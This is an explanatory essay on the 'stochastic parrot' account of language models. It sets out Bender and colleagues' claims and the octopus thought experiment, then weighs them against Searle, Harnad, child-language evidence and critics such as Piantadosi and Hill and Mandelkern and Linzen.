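# The stochastic parrot account of language models and how much it explains

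## What does it mean to call a language model a stochastic parrot?

"Stochastic parrot" is a description of language models, the systems that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) to convey that these systems put words together by probability and attach no meaning to them. In statistics, a stochastic process is a random one whose individual outcomes are unpredictable but follow definite odds, and to parrot is to repeat without understanding. The phrase has since become a slogan in a wider debate over whether language models understand anything, and people in that debate often mean different things by it.

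### From text to probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next piece. The pieces, or tokens, are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. To write, a program runs the model on the text so far, picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. (Some models, such as Google's BERT, fill gaps in the middle of a text instead.)

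The simplest way to get the probabilities is to count. Suppose that the entire training text consists of "The sailor opened the cage and fed the parrot", three times over, and "The farmer opened the stable and fed the horse", twice. An n-gram model keeps a table of word sequences of length n, with the number of times each occurs. If n is 3, the model computes the next word from the two before it:

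$$P(\text{parrot} \mid \text{fed the}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{fed the parrot})}{\text{count}(\text{fed the})} = \frac{3}{5}$$

"Horse" gets the other two fifths. The probabilities are the same for the prompt "The farmer opened the stable and fed the", and "parrot" is still the most likely next word, because "farmer" and "stable" lie outside the two-word window. Raising n to 6 brings "stable" inside and fixes this sentence, but adding a few more words between "stable" and "fed" breaks it again. Longer windows also make the data too sparse. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word sequences, and any real collection of text contains only a tiny fraction of them, so nearly every count is zero. Bender and colleagues say such models usually use a context of five words or fewer, and they mention one for English whose table held 1.8 trillion n-grams.

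A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, keeps no table. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer an operation named attention mixes into the numbers at one position some of the numbers from earlier positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. The list at the final "the" can in this way pick up something from "stable", whether that word stands three places back or three thousand. After the last layer the model computes a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities:

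$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 4 for "horse", 1 for "parrot" and 0 for "seed", their probabilities would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

The scores depend on the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. In pretraining, a program runs the model over real text and at each point compares its probabilities with the token that comes next. The penalty is $-\ln P$ of that token, which in the example is 0.07 if the next word is "horse" and 3.07 if it is "parrot". The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. No one supplies a definition of a stable, so if the parameters come to encode that stables go with horses, it is because this lowers the penalty.

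After pretraining, developers adjust the same parameters further in post-training, using example conversations, people's ratings of answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) emphasizes this stage, since the phrase "stochastic parrot" dates from when such training was just beginning. A post-trained model still generates text the same way. Miller (2026), in *Humanity's Best Invention*, regards the phrase as a "dig" but grants that frontier models produce one token after another, with some randomness in each choice. However, the probabilities no longer estimate how a page on the internet would continue, because developers have adjusted them to favor answers that score well in training.

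The 2021 paper defines a language model as a system trained on string prediction. It takes the definition from an earlier paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who restrict the term to systems with no other training. Read strictly, this definition excludes every chatbot now on sale. Bender uses "stochastic parrot" more broadly. In Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview about the metaphor, she applies it to the AI-written overviews at the top of Google's search results. An experiment on a current chatbot is therefore relevant to the phrase as people use it, but may not apply to language models as the 2021 paper defines them.

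### A paper about costs

Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major also worked. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google. Their paper is subtitled "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and most of it is about that question. In 2019, BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. A year later, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes, and by 2021 Google's Switch-C had reached 1.6 trillion parameters. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, Weil (2023) rightly describes the paper as a synthesis of existing criticisms rather than new research.

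Bender and colleagues first criticize the energy used to train language models. They cite an estimate that training one transformer, together with an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They add that the people most harmed by climate change seldom speak the languages these models are built for. Their second criticism is that the training text is skewed toward some groups. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. Filtering can make the skew worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which excluded pornography but also a good deal of writing by gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues recommend collecting only as much text as a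 project can document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that research was being misdirected. Models were beating tests of language understanding, according to the paper by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, and researchers were spending their time creating new tests for the models to beat.

The parrot enters only in section 6.1, "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder", as a step toward a list of harms. People take fluent text for the words of someone who stands behind it. If nobody does, they can come to grief. The authors describe how GPT-3 could fill an extremist message board with apparent sympathizers, and how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". (As they note, the translation case differs from the rest in that a human being did mean something at the outset.)

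When they wrote this, the danger was mostly hypothetical. In the interview with Costello and colleagues, Bender recalls that she and her coauthors felt they were "on thin ice" with the section, because in late 2020 people mainly used language models as parts of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for example, one component proposes several strings of words that fit a sound recording, and the language model ranks them by how much they resemble ordinary text. The information comes from the speaker. OpenAI had begun to promote models as standalone text generators only with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The term "large language model" was also new. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that its 2019 article about BERT never used it.

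### Six claims in one passage

Section 6.1 opens with a sample of GPT-3's output. Two researchers had given the model a few questions and answers about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary company, and it continued in the same format with a long, orderly paragraph on the group's leader. Bender and colleagues grant that the paragraph is fluent but call it only "seemingly" coherent. They argue that people understand one another by working out what the other person believes and wants and what the two of them already share. People do this even with a writer they have never met, by building up a partial picture of that writer from the page, and they keep doing it when the text comes from a machine. Bender and colleagues then define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how they combine,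 "but without any reference to meaning".

At least six claims are packed into this passage:

1. The process claim: a model produces text by combining observed sequences according to how often they go together.
2. The meaning claim: a system trained only on form, the observable side of language such as marks and sounds, cannot learn meaning.
3. The intent claim: no communicative intent lies behind the text, that is, nothing that a speaker wants to bring about in a hearer by saying it.
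4. The world-model claim: the text has no grounding in any model of the world.
5. The reader-model claim: the text has no grounding in any model of the reader's state of mind.
6. The audience claim: the people who read the text supply its coherence.

All six claims are plausible for an n-gram model, which may be why they seem like a single claim. In other cases, only some of them hold. A program that turns thermometer readings into sentences for a weather page produces text with a firm connection to the world, but it intends nothing. A tourist who reads a line aloud from a phrasebook wants something from the waiter, but may not know what any of the words mean. So finding a model of the world inside a transformer refutes the world-model claim but doesn't address the claim about intent.

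The claims also have unequal support. Bender and colleagues defend the intent, world-model and reader-model claims together, on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. That is a fair reason to doubt that a model has intentions toward a reader, but it is much weaker support for the world-model claim. A list of chess moves doesn't share thoughts with anyone, yet it contains enough information to work out where every piece stands. The meaning claim rests on a separate argument in an earlier paper by Bender and Koller, who imagine an octopus that learns English by listening in on a telegraph cable.

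The process claim is the closest to engineering, but it is ambiguous. It describes the n-gram table almost exactly. Whether it describes a transformer depends on how long a "sequence" has to be. If whole phrases count and single words do not, the claim is substantial and could be false. If one word is enough, every English sentence anyone has written is stitched together from observed sequences, and the claim no longer distinguishes models from people. Large models do sometimes reproduce long stretches of their training text. The paper cites work that extracted personal information from a model in this way and found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones. But this copying doesn't show how models produce the rest of their text.

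A footnote in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses a language model inside a larger system that steers it toward a topic or style, and says this steering does not amount to communicative intent. It says one clear way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. On that criterion, intent depends partly on who is accountable, so measuring a model's internals could not by itself settle whether the model has intent.

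In a mild form, the audience claim holds for all reading, since "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" itself holds that people bring the same faculties to a novel or a letter. The claim counts against language models only when combined with the claim that their text has no intended meaning for the reader to recover.

### How the phrase spread

Language models were being compared to parrots before 2021. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a symposium that the philosophy site Daily Nous published in July 2020, Regina Rini imagines people online no longer caring whether they are dealing with a human being or "an all-electronic statistical parrot". Her view of GPT-3 is more generous than the phrase suggests, since she describes it as a statistical abstraction of what millions of minds have written. In the same symposium, Justin Khoo writes that bots speak only as parrots do, with no intention to communicate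 and no knowledge of what their symbols express, and concludes that free-speech principles do not protect their output. Eight months later, Bender and her co-authors added an account of what the parroting consists in.

Google's handling of the paper then made it famous. According to Weil, the company approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to remove their names. Gebru refused and lost her job in December 2020. Mitchell, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", lost hers the following February. Both regard losing their jobs as retaliation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, said the paper had not met the company's bar for publication. Bender's page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, lists an MIT Technology Review article on the paper's contents dated December 4, 2020, three months before the authors presented the paper at the conference.

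On December 4, 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke applies the process claim to everybody, so that the claim no longer counts against machines. Bender told Weil that people who argue this way want so badly for the models to be intelligent that they are willing to devalue themselves to match. She gave a more substantive answer in the interview with Costello and colleagues, where she said that people who know a language always encounter its form together with some hypothesis about what the speaker meant, whereas a model's training data consists of form alone. Whether or not that answer succeeds, it relies on the meaning claim, since the process claim alone does not rebut Altman.

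The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. The linguist Ben Zimmer explains in Planet Word's *Words & Language* that the society created the category for that year's vote. The society's *2023 word of the year press release* defines a stochastic parrot as a large language model that can produce plausible text "without having any understanding". This definition keeps the original account's denial of meaning but omits nearly everything else, including the role of readers.

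By then the phrase was also an insult. Bender says in the same interview that people with a stake in AI took it as a slur on the machines and then began to use it against one another. She considers it a plain description of a language model, but dehumanizing when applied to a person. She also regrets the noun, because real parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind", and the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor. The word "stochastic" is there to meet the obvious objection that chatbots seldom repeat their training text word for word. They parrot it back with random variation, according to a probability distribution.

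Headlines have stretched the phrase to cover AI as a whole. Bender's list of her press appearances, *Media*, includes a Swiss broadcast from July 2025 whose title describes AI as a stochastic parrot with no capacity for reasoning. She objected to this use twice in 2026, in a May post titled *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* and in a June interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. She says the phrase describes language models, not "AI", and more exactly, according to AInauten's summary of the interview, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, language models used to generate synthetic text. (She also denies that it names a hypothesis that experiments could confirm or refute.) The restriction follows from her view, argued in Bender (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her examples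 of what is sold under that name include programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or match photographs of faces. It would make no sense to say that a chess program stitches together linguistic forms.

Even some sympathetic readers now think the analogy fits language models less well than it did. Salvaggio (2026), in a close reading of the 2021 passage, calls it "increasingly contested". In *on flocks*, Salvaggio explains moving away from the analogy when describing agentic systems, which run language models repeatedly and connect them to other software so that they can carry out tasks. A diagram of how the agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work together prompted the change, and Salvaggio proposes "stochastic flocks" instead. Language models are again parts of larger systems, as they were when Bender and her co-authors raised their concerns, but the other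 parts are now often language models too.

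## Why might a system trained only on text be unable to learn meaning?

The claim about meaning is older than the parrot paper. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller then worked out their side of that argument in full in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They argue that no system can learn what language means if its training data contain only form. They present this as a limit in principle, for any kind of model and any quantity of text, so their argument depends heavily on what they mean by "meaning".

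### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller count pixels, bytes and movements of the mouth as form, along with marks on a page. Meaning connects form to something that is not language. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of speakers' communicative intents. Meaning is then a relation between the two sets:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

The product E × I contains every pairing of an expression with an intent, and M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. One expression usually belongs to many pairs. A dinner guest can say "It's cold in here" to get someone to close a window, or to explain why she is still wearing her coat. Understanding an utterance means recovering i, given e. The intent must concern something outside language, but this can be something non-physical, such as a bank account or a computer file system.

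Something does stay the same each time the guest uses the sentence, namely that the temperature around her is low. This is its standing meaning. If S is the set of standing meanings, a language such as English supplies another relation:

$$C \subseteq E \times S$$

In conversation, the speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning s suits her intent i. The hearer gets s from the words, then works out i from s, the situation and a guess about what is on the speaker's mind. Bender and Koller don't choose among the competing theories of what s is. They require only that it have an interpretation, such as a way to check a sentence against the facts. A diagram of who did what to whom in a sentence doesn't qualify, because it is just more notation. They accept that a system could perhaps learn such diagrams from form alone.

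Their claim covers both relations. The claim that a model misses M would surprise few people, since M depends on a speaker's purposes on a particular occasion. The claim that it also misses C is bolder, because it implies that a model could process every English sentence on the internet without learning what "cold" stands for.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands. Each finds a telegraph, and they message each other through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus on the sea floor, taps the cable. It cannot see either island and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict how B will answer A, and it notices which words turn up in similar contexts. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

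At first A just wants to chat. In Bender's slides for a May 2020 University of Washington lecture, *Linguistic semantics and NLP*, one islander admires the sunset and the other replies that it reminds them of lava lamps. Bender and Koller accept that O could keep up this kind of conversation, because small talk mostly serves to keep people company and a reply only has to fit what came before it. They conclude that a system can hold a passable conversation without learning any meaning.

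Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it couldn't follow the instructions even if it had the materials. But B used to greet A's projects with praise, so O replies that the idea is cool and congratulates A. A may well be satisfied. O's reply means something only because A interprets it, which supports the audience claim that the parrot paper took up a year later.

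Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. A stock phrase won't help, and Bender and Koller expect the deception to fail here. In an appendix, they put a similar question to GPT-2, which gave useless advice. The bear example is meant to show that a lack of meaning eventually affects behavior, because some replies have to fit the things the words refer to.

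The bear is the least convincing part of the story. To help A, one has to know how bears behave and be able to improvise, as well as know what "bear" and "stick" refer to. Plenty of people who understand every word of A's message would have nothing useful to say. A system could also pass on good advice from a survival manual without ever having met a bear. O has overheard only two people's conversation, but the training text of a large language model includes such manuals. So O's success or failure at helping A would not prove whether it had learned meaning.

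### Java without outputs, photographs without captions

Bender and Koller acknowledge that the story mixes learning meaning with reasoning about the world, and they add two cases that separate them. In the first, they imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and then asking it to execute a program. The model gets only the code, without a compiler or any record of what the programs do when they run. The meaning of a Java program is easy to define because it is a function from inputs to outputs and hardly involves speakers' purposes. For example, the result of `7 / 2` is 3, because Java discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers. A model could be trained on a million programs that use this expression correctly, but the code alone would not show whether the result is 3 or 3.5.

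The other case uses English. A model trains on a large body of text and also has access to a large collection of photographs, with no captions and nothing else to connect the pictures to the text. The test consists of a new photograph and a question, such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping. The system may have found that "dog" behaves much like "cat" in sentences. It may also have learned to group pictures of dogs together. But nobody has ever shown it that the word goes with the pictures. (*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) disputes this case, on the evidence that the two kinds of system arrange their concepts in similar ways.)

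Bender and Koller themselves call these tests "ridiculous" and "patently unfair". They care less about the failure than about its cause, which is that something is missing from the training data. These tests support the claim about meaning better than the bear example does, because neither requires inventiveness.

### The argument in steps

With the stories removed, the argument has five premises:

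1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language. (Definition)
2. To learn the meaning of a language is to acquire that relation: C at the least, and M for full understanding. (Definition)
3. A language model is a system trained only to predict form. (Definition)
4. A machine learning system cannot learn information that is absent from its training data. (Claim about learning)
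5. Training data that consist only of form contain no information about how form relates to things outside language. (Claim about learning)
6. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning. (Conclusion)

Bender's slides make the same argument and add that people resist it because text seems to contain its own meaning, though only to those who already speak the language.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reads Bender and Koller as ruling out understanding from form alone by definition. That is nearly right, but premises 1 to 3 settle only what a system would have to learn, and only premise 5 rules out learning it from text. The definitions still matter a great deal. According to *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), the argument is convincing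 under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" and not under others. If meaning requires a link to nonlinguistic reality, a translation system that uses a rich internal model of the world still works without reference to meaning, as long as it built that model from language alone. The meaning claim could therefore be true even if the world-model claim is false.

Premise 4 needs a small repair, because a learner can also draw on whatever its designers built into it. Premise 5 is harder to assess. Another pair of islanders might speak a language that looks exactly like English but has different meanings. For them "coconut" refers to mangos, "crack" refers to peeling, and the other words are reassigned so that their messages match A's and B's letter for letter. O could not tell which pair it was overhearing. If meanings can always be reassigned this way, text alone never determines what "coconut"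 refers to, and premise 5 is true as a statement about reference. However, O would still have learned that a "coconut" is something people "crack", and millions of such facts form a detailed pattern of how things in the world are connected. If that pattern counts as information about the relation, premise 5 is false.

Whether it should count is a philosophical question. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the octopus story is most convincing to those who assume that only causal or informational links to the world can ground a word. Without that assumption, a close enough match between the pattern in text and the pattern in the world might also ground it. Bender and Koller partly accept the weaker reading of premise 5. They say that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", which they describe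 as a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

### Two older arguments

Textbooks often present the octopus argument as the latest in a line of skeptical arguments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) places it after the Chinese Room and the symbol grounding problem. The three are similar, but they differ on what a machine could do and on what would help it learn meaning.

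In his Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself shut in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. The rulebook tells him which characters to send back based on the shapes of the ones he receives. Searle stipulates that nobody outside could distinguish his answers from a Chinese speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, he argues, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

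Searle thus grants the machine perfect performance, while Bender and Koller expect O to be found out. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells the octopus story so that the islanders might never notice the switch, and acknowledges that this departs from the original. The change matters because the original story includes a prediction that O will fail in such emergencies, and a text-only system that handled them well would be evidence against that prediction. No success by a chatbot could count against Searle's argument, because he assumes success from the start.

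Bender and Koller also disagree with Searle about the remedy. Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it could connect "hamburger" with hamburgers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle replied that a camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside still wouldn't understand them. Bender and Koller believe that photographs or records of interaction could supply what text lacks. This puts them closer to Searle's critics, because they object to one kind of training data, whereas Searle argued that computation of any kind is not enough for understanding.

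They have more in common with the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese characters only with other Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might manage this with difficulty, since people have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible to learn a first language this way. O would have to learn the language as a first language, because it has no earlier language to translate into and no experience of life on land.

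Harnad's solution is to ground a basic stock of words in the senses. A learner acquires detectors for the features that distinguish horses from other things and attaches the name "horse" to what they detect. The learner can then pick up other words from descriptions, as when someone who knows "horse" and "building" learns "stable" from a sentence. Harnad considered neural networks a natural candidate for learning the detectors, so his objection is to symbols that connect only to other symbols, whatever machinery processes them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly describes the octopus as his problem updated for statistical learners. His proposal also implies that a learner with some grounded words can learn a great deal more from text, and the dispute over language models is about whether they have any grounded words to start from.

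### How children learn

Bender and Koller argue that children learn language from people with whom they share a world, not just by hearing it. This is their reply to the objection that hearing language seems to be enough for children to learn it.

The best-known evidence comes from a study by the psychologist Patricia Kuhl and colleagues. Before their first birthday, babies who hear only English lose the ability to tell certain Mandarin sounds apart. *The Developing Social Brain* describes how the researchers tried to reverse this in three groups of nine-month-olds. A Mandarin speaker played with and read to one group, another group watched films of the same speaker, and the third listened through headphones. After 12 sessions, according to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, only the babies who had met the speaker in person could distinguish the sounds. There are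 similar reports from outside the laboratory. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* mentions deaf parents who tried and failed to teach their hearing children spoken English by television.

This is good evidence about children, but it transfers poorly to machines. Television isn't form alone, since it shows pictures along with the speech, so the failure suggests that children need company more than that they need grounding. And what Kuhl's babies failed to pick up was a distinction between sounds, which belongs to form. Language models learn form very well from text and without any company, so they evidently don't share this limitation. (*Mother–infant social and language interactions at 3 months* says that babies of this age need a live person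 to learn new words too, which comes closer to meaning.)

Bender and Koller emphasize joint attention, in which a child and a caregiver attend to the same thing and both know it. They cite an experiment in which toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word from someone who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Other studies found that toddlers had larger vocabularies if their caregivers tended to name whatever the child was already looking at, and that babies who followed an adult's gaze more at 10 or 11 months understood more words 7 or 8 months later.

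Since 2020 this evidence has become more mixed. *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors* cites a review in which most studies of joint attention and language found no link. In *Capturing Joint Attention*, Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the uncertainty to researchers never having agreed on how to define or measure joint attention. Some recent results still favor the older view. *Caregivers Use Joint Attention to Support Sign Language Acquisition in Deaf Children* reports that, among 36 deaf children, those whose caregivers succeeded more often in establishing joint attention and kept it up for longer knew more signs. But this correlation could also arise because children who know more signs are easier to engage.

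Even if children turned out to need joint attention to learn meaning, it would take a further step to show that machines can't learn it from text alone. Bender and Koller write that because children don't learn meaning from form alone, "we should not expect machines to do so either". That is a reasonable default expectation, but it doesn't show that learning meaning this way is impossible for machines. Premise 5 has to establish that without the evidence from children.

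### More text, and what counts as more than text

Bender and Koller argue that quantity makes no difference, in reply to the objection that there is now so much text that it must be enough. O could listen for as long as it liked and would still lack the same thing. They also think O could not keep producing suitable replies without learning any meaning, because people keep forming new intents about their changing lives and surroundings, and O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs".

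This reply assumes that a system without meaning has to store its answers one by one. Arithmetic is a counterexample. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits would have 10⁴⁰ entries, but a child can work out any of them with a short method. A learner that can find compact procedures in its data may therefore be able to answer new questions. O already does a little of this when it treats words from similar contexts as interchangeable. So the memorization argument works against an n-gram table, but not against a transformer unless transformers only look up stored answers.

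Bender and Koller also make concessions that leave their claim narrower than its slogan suggests. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction, to the extent that such data represent what speakers intend. They also exclude models trained on labeled tasks from the claim. A reading comprehension dataset, for example, specifies how one piece of text relates to another, and they say a sophisticated network might learn some aspects of meaning from it. Although the labels are also strings, on this account they go beyond form because a person has declared that they stand for a relation such as "entails".

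The most interesting concession concerns Java. The code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether another program gives the right output. A test might state that `7 / 2` should equal 3. Bender and Koller agree that this amounts to partial grounding, from which a learner could conceivably acquire the meaning of Java, but they add that its developer would first have to equip it to recognize and interpret the tests. That condition looks too strict. In ordinary pretraining a model pays a penalty if it predicts 3.5 where the test has 3, whether or not anyone has told it what a unit test is. And once a collection of pure text can contain some grounding, the claim that form carries no information about meaning no longer holds for text in general. It depends on what the text includes. (Coding agents now get feedback of this kind whenever they run a program, although, as van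 Duijn and colleagues note, it reaches the model mostly as more text.)

In 2018 researchers built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any matching sentences. Bender and Koller write that if such a system became as accurate as one trained on human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. But they also suggest a reply, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language. They could give the same reply about any new ability a text-only system acquired, including the ability to give sound advice about bears. Their conclusion would then be safe from counterexamples, but it would no longer rule out any ability.

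## Is it true that meaning cannot be learned from text alone?

Critics of Bender and Koller disagree about which premise to reject. Some reject the definition of meaning as a relation between words and something outside language. Others accept the definition but deny that a speaker has to know that relation, or argue that text contains information about it. The field has not settled the question. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, researchers in language processing split about evenly on it.

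### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which they think assumes that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. They give several counterexamples. People understand "justice" although nobody can point to it, and "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. People also once understood "the morning star" and "the evening star" without knowing that both refer to Venus.

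Piantadosi and Hill's main example is "postage stamp". Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but they would also accept a stamp made of clear glass, a stamp larger than a house for very large packages, or, among intelligent ants, a stamp made of pheromones. Nobody has considered all of these in advance, so knowing the word can't consist of knowing a list of things it could refer to. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to "pay", "letter" and "deliver", which philosophers call its conceptual role. When credit cards introduced a new way to pay, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with one.

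If this is right, text is good evidence about meaning, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They also conclude that researchers have to look at how a model's internal states relate to one another to determine whether it has meanings. On this view, researchers can't settle the question from the model's architecture or from what its training data lack, which is the basis of Bender and Koller's argument.

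The list of awkward words weakens Bender and Koller's argument less than it seems to, because they never required a physical referent. They could accept everything about stamps and add that "pay" and "deliver" must still connect somewhere to actual payments and deliveries. Piantadosi and Hill partly agree, since they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. They also agree that the octopus lacks some knowledge of coconuts, such as what they look like.

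A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that a word's conceptual role leaves out what the word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell it for AI readers in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both say the same things about "water" and draw the same inferences. But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. The same applies to the islanders whose messages about mangos match A and B's messages about coconuts letter for letter. Twin Earth suggests that Piantadosi and Hill claim too much when they write that having the right relationships between concepts allows a person to determine what a word refers to.

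So this reply changes the definition of meaning. If meaning is conceptual role, the claim that it cannot be learned from text alone is false, and the open question is how much of that role a given model learns. If meaning also includes reference, the reply does not refute the claim about reference. Such theories are also hard to apply to machines. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) discusses a wider family of theories on which words refer to the world as speakers conceive of it, and notes that these theories assume a speaker who is conscious of that conception. Anyone who applies them to a language model has to replace that assumption.

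### Understanding as use

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object to treating understanding as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. One person can show that she understands the instruction "perform a backflip and land in a split" by writing sensibly about acrobatics, another by pointing to a gymnast doing it, and a third by trying it and failing. If someone carrying a heavy load looks at you and calls out "door!", and you answer "yes, it is", you know what the word refers to but have missed the request to open the door.

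Sahlgren and Carlsson separate knowledge of how expressions relate within a language from the abilities to pick out things in the world, grasp other people's intentions and carry out actions. They think text can teach the first, and they see no theoretical reason to deny that this knowledge is real understanding. They also argue against defining understanding as the recovery of a speaker's intent. A simple scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables can sort a customer's replies into a fixed set of intents. By that definition, it would understand language more fully than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading comprehension, which seems absurd.

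The restaurant example works against a definition of meaning that mentions only intent. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot's programmer supplied the intents, and that their account also includes standing meaning. The two sides are closer than the title "The Singleton Fallacy" suggests. Sahlgren and Carlsson accept that a model trained only on text couldn't recognize a bear or physically follow an instruction, and Bender and Koller's complaint was that such a model has no connection to bears. Sahlgren and Carlsson's distinctions narrow the claim about meaning to understanding that reaches outside language.

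Lupyan (2025) makes a blunter case in *Large language models have learned to use language*. Some linguists fault chatbots for failing to diagram a sentence's structure as their theory requires. Lupyan responds with the example of a five-year-old who uses language very well but can't draw such a diagram either, and writes, "What counts is use!" Lupyan also criticizes a 2025 book by Bender and Alex Hanna that describes language models as manipulating form without understanding. Lupyan thinks this description insults the 800 million people who use ChatGPT every week, because it implies that they can't tell competent language use from parroting.

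The comparison with the child is a good reply to a demand for explicit grammatical theory, but grammar belongs to form, and Bender and Koller never denied that models learn form. The appeal to ChatGPT's users begs the question, since the audience claim predicts that people will find sense in fluent text whether or not anyone put it there. Lupyan's evidence also comes mostly from systems that have had training that Bender and Koller's definition of a language model excludes. If use is the criterion, these systems meet it best. As Lupyan says, models that have only been pretrained make "lousy conversationalists", and the public ignored GPT-3 but was amazed by its post-trained version, ChatGPT.

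### Words with a history

Putnam's example is part of a tradition called externalism, which holds that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that examining only the person who says "John is in Paris" won't reveal what "Paris" refers to, because the history of the name determines that. Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models.

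"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" compares two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants crawling through sand might happen to trace the letters, or a logic student named Luke might text the sentence to a friend. The ants state nothing, but Luke makes a false statement about Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem. Luke has no contact with Peano. He has read one mistaken line about him, and his only substantive belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel instead. Luke still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. Ordinary nouns can work this way too. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and calls it a beech, the remark is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches when that person uses it.

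A language model trains on sentences that people wrote while referring to things. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the history of those sentences may be enough to make the model's words refer, even though the model has no access to that history. On this view, the octopus in the islander puzzle refers to coconuts with "coconut" if it taps A and B's cable, and to mangos if it taps the other pair's. The octopus can't tell which cable it has tapped, but Luke's words also referred even though he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel.

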